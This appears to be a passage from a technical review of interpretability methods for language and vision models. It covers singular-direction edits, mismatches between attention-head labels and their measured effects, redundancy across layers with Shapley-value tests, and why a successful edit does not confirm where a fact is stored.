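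An attempt to suppress nudity and violence had much less effect. The researchers searched a mixed collection of safe and unsafe material and measured how often the matching safe item appeared in the top ten results. The edit raised this rate from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent for unsafe text queries and from 38.9 to 40.4 per cent for unsafe image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained to avoid such material, scored 46.3 and 62.3 per cent. The edit may have had little effect because the labels for unsafe directions are wrong, or because the same information reaches the output through feed-forward blocks, earlier layers or the text encoder.

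In a third test, the researchers strengthened directions related to a classification task and weakened the rest. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures, while random scaling lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. These gains are too small to be convincing without error ranges.

The edits test whether labels help in choosing directions within the last four layers, and the Waterbirds result suggests that they do. None of the edits compares one layer with another. A test of location would repeat the background edit separately in each layer, along with random removals in each layer.

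### When labels and effects disagree

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the word lists of attention heads in Pythia-6.9B with the heads' effects. Each prompt makes a false statement and then repeats it with the answer left out, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". They measured whether each head's output favoured the true answer or the false one, and split the results by subject.

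One head in layer 20 matched its labels well. Its singular directions clearly concerned places and languages, and it favoured the true answer mainly on questions about those subjects. The match failed for a head in layer 21, which favoured the true answer on questions about organisations although its directions listed words for food, clothing and hobbies. Its effect was also much smaller.

The other mismatches are harder to dismiss. A head in layer 24 had clear geographical word lists, but it favoured false answers about locations and true answers about languages. The head that most favoured false answers overall was in layer 15, and its directions were about grammar, with no particular subject. A profile of geographical words would count the layer 24 head without showing its opposite effects, and would miss the layer 15 head.

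The same study also shows how an intervention can work for an unexpected reason. In GPT-2 small, the researchers multiplied by 10 the attention from two heads in the last two layers to the false word. True answers rose from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. The same change to random heads in those layers had little effect, so the choice of heads mattered, but this does not establish that the chosen heads store facts.

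However, when the researchers replaced the false statement in the prompt with a true one, strengthening the same heads made GPT-2 less accurate. At 10 times the normal attention, it gave the true answer less than 70 per cent of the time, even though the prompt contained it. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general. Many of the original questions contained the answer in their subject. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 answered 71 per cent of those questions correctly, but only 23 per cent of the others.

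A test of a legal profile could go wrong in the same way if its prompts already contained the expected legal word. Removing a direction that helps the model copy words from the prompt would then lower that word's probability, even if the direction had nothing to do with law. Prompts without the word avoid this problem.

### Several layers doing the same work

If removing a layer's legal directions changes nothing, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may not use those directions, or other layers may do the same processing. Millidge and Black suspected that the second explained the small effects they found, because similar processing seemed to happen in many layers and blocks at once.

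Suppose layers 16 and 18 each write 4 units along a direction associated with law, and a neuron in layer 20 raises the score for "court" whenever the total exceeds 3 units. Removing the direction from only one layer's output leaves 4 units, so the score doesn't change. Removing it from both leaves none, and the score falls by 6. Testing one layer at a time would therefore show no effect for either layer, even though the neuron's contribution to the score depends entirely on them.

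The learned masks in GPT-2 small may reflect a similar overlap. On the task with years, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi measured how often each direction in one layer 9 head's QK matrix gave its highest score to the year that mattered. A direction that did so in 91 per cent of prompts received a mask close to zero, while another that did so in 73 per cent received a mask of 1. Training penalises every direction it keeps, so it can discard one whose effect others already provide. A low mask therefore doesn't show that a direction is inactive in the original model.

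Removing directions from several layers at once can reveal this overlap. If the profile peaks in layers 15 to 20, a researcher can remove the legal directions from all six layers together and compare the effect with the sum of the six separate effects. A combined effect much larger than the sum suggests that the layers can substitute for one another. The controls should remove the same number of other directions, matched in strength, from the same six layers, because many small disturbances can also add up to a large effect.

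The reverse test removes legal directions from every layer except one. In the example, keeping them only in layer 16 or only in layer 18 preserves the full score for "court", so either layer is sufficient. Keeping them only in layer 3 would leave the score at its low value. Testing all 24 layers this way would take 24 versions of the model.

Testing every combination of 24 layers would take almost 17 million versions of the model. A more practical method is to remove layers one at a time in random order and record how much each removal adds to the effect. A hundred random orders take about 2,400 versions. Averaging over many orders estimates each layer's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. In the example, whichever of the two layers is removed second causes the whole fall of 6, so each layer's average is 3. These averages can then replace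 the single-layer effects when checking the profile.

Removing the labelled directions from every layer together can leave legal predictions unharmed for reasons unrelated to redundancy. The labeller may have missed many legal directions, or the SVD may have mixed law with other subjects. Removing the legal part of the stream itself, using a direction from activations, helps tell these cases apart. If this harms legal predictions but the joint removal does not, the labelled directions leave out something important.

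### Why successful edits don't confirm a location

Checking whether edits to a concept work best in the layers that the profile ranks highest would be a poor test, because tracing barely helped Hase and colleagues predict where an edit would succeed. As in the Space Needle example, an engineer can overwrite an answer at a layer that the original answer didn't depend on.

Hase and colleagues considered whether the mismatch arose because ordinary editing and tracing test different things, so they tried several editing tasks designed to resemble tracing more closely. In one of them, editing success was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better. Tracing may still correctly identify where a model uses a fact, but these results count against using that location to choose where to edit, and against treating a successful edit as proof of the location.

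*From Weights to Concepts* used interpretation to choose the directions for its successful Waterbirds edit, but fixed the four layers in advance. This result is compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, which concern the choice of layer.

Earlier work used SVD to improve models without labelling any directions. In *The Truth Is in There* (2023), Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced layer-selective rank reduction, which keeps the leading singular directions of a chosen matrix and deletes the rest. They found that this could improve a model's accuracy without further training, especially when they changed feed-forward matrices in later layers. The deleted directions had presumably been interfering with the right answers.

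But removing the smallest singular values badly damaged the fine-tuned BERT that Staats and colleagues tested, so a direction's singular value doesn't reliably predict whether removing that direction will help or harm the model.

Layer-selective rank reduction also depends on a search over layers, matrices and the number of directions to keep. With that many choices, some will look good on a particular set of questions by luck. The same applies to a profile test that tries many layers, thresholds and combinations. A researcher should make those choices on one set of prompts and measure the effects on another. They should also report the sign of each effect, because if removing legal directions from a layer makes legal words more likely, that layer was probably suppressing them.
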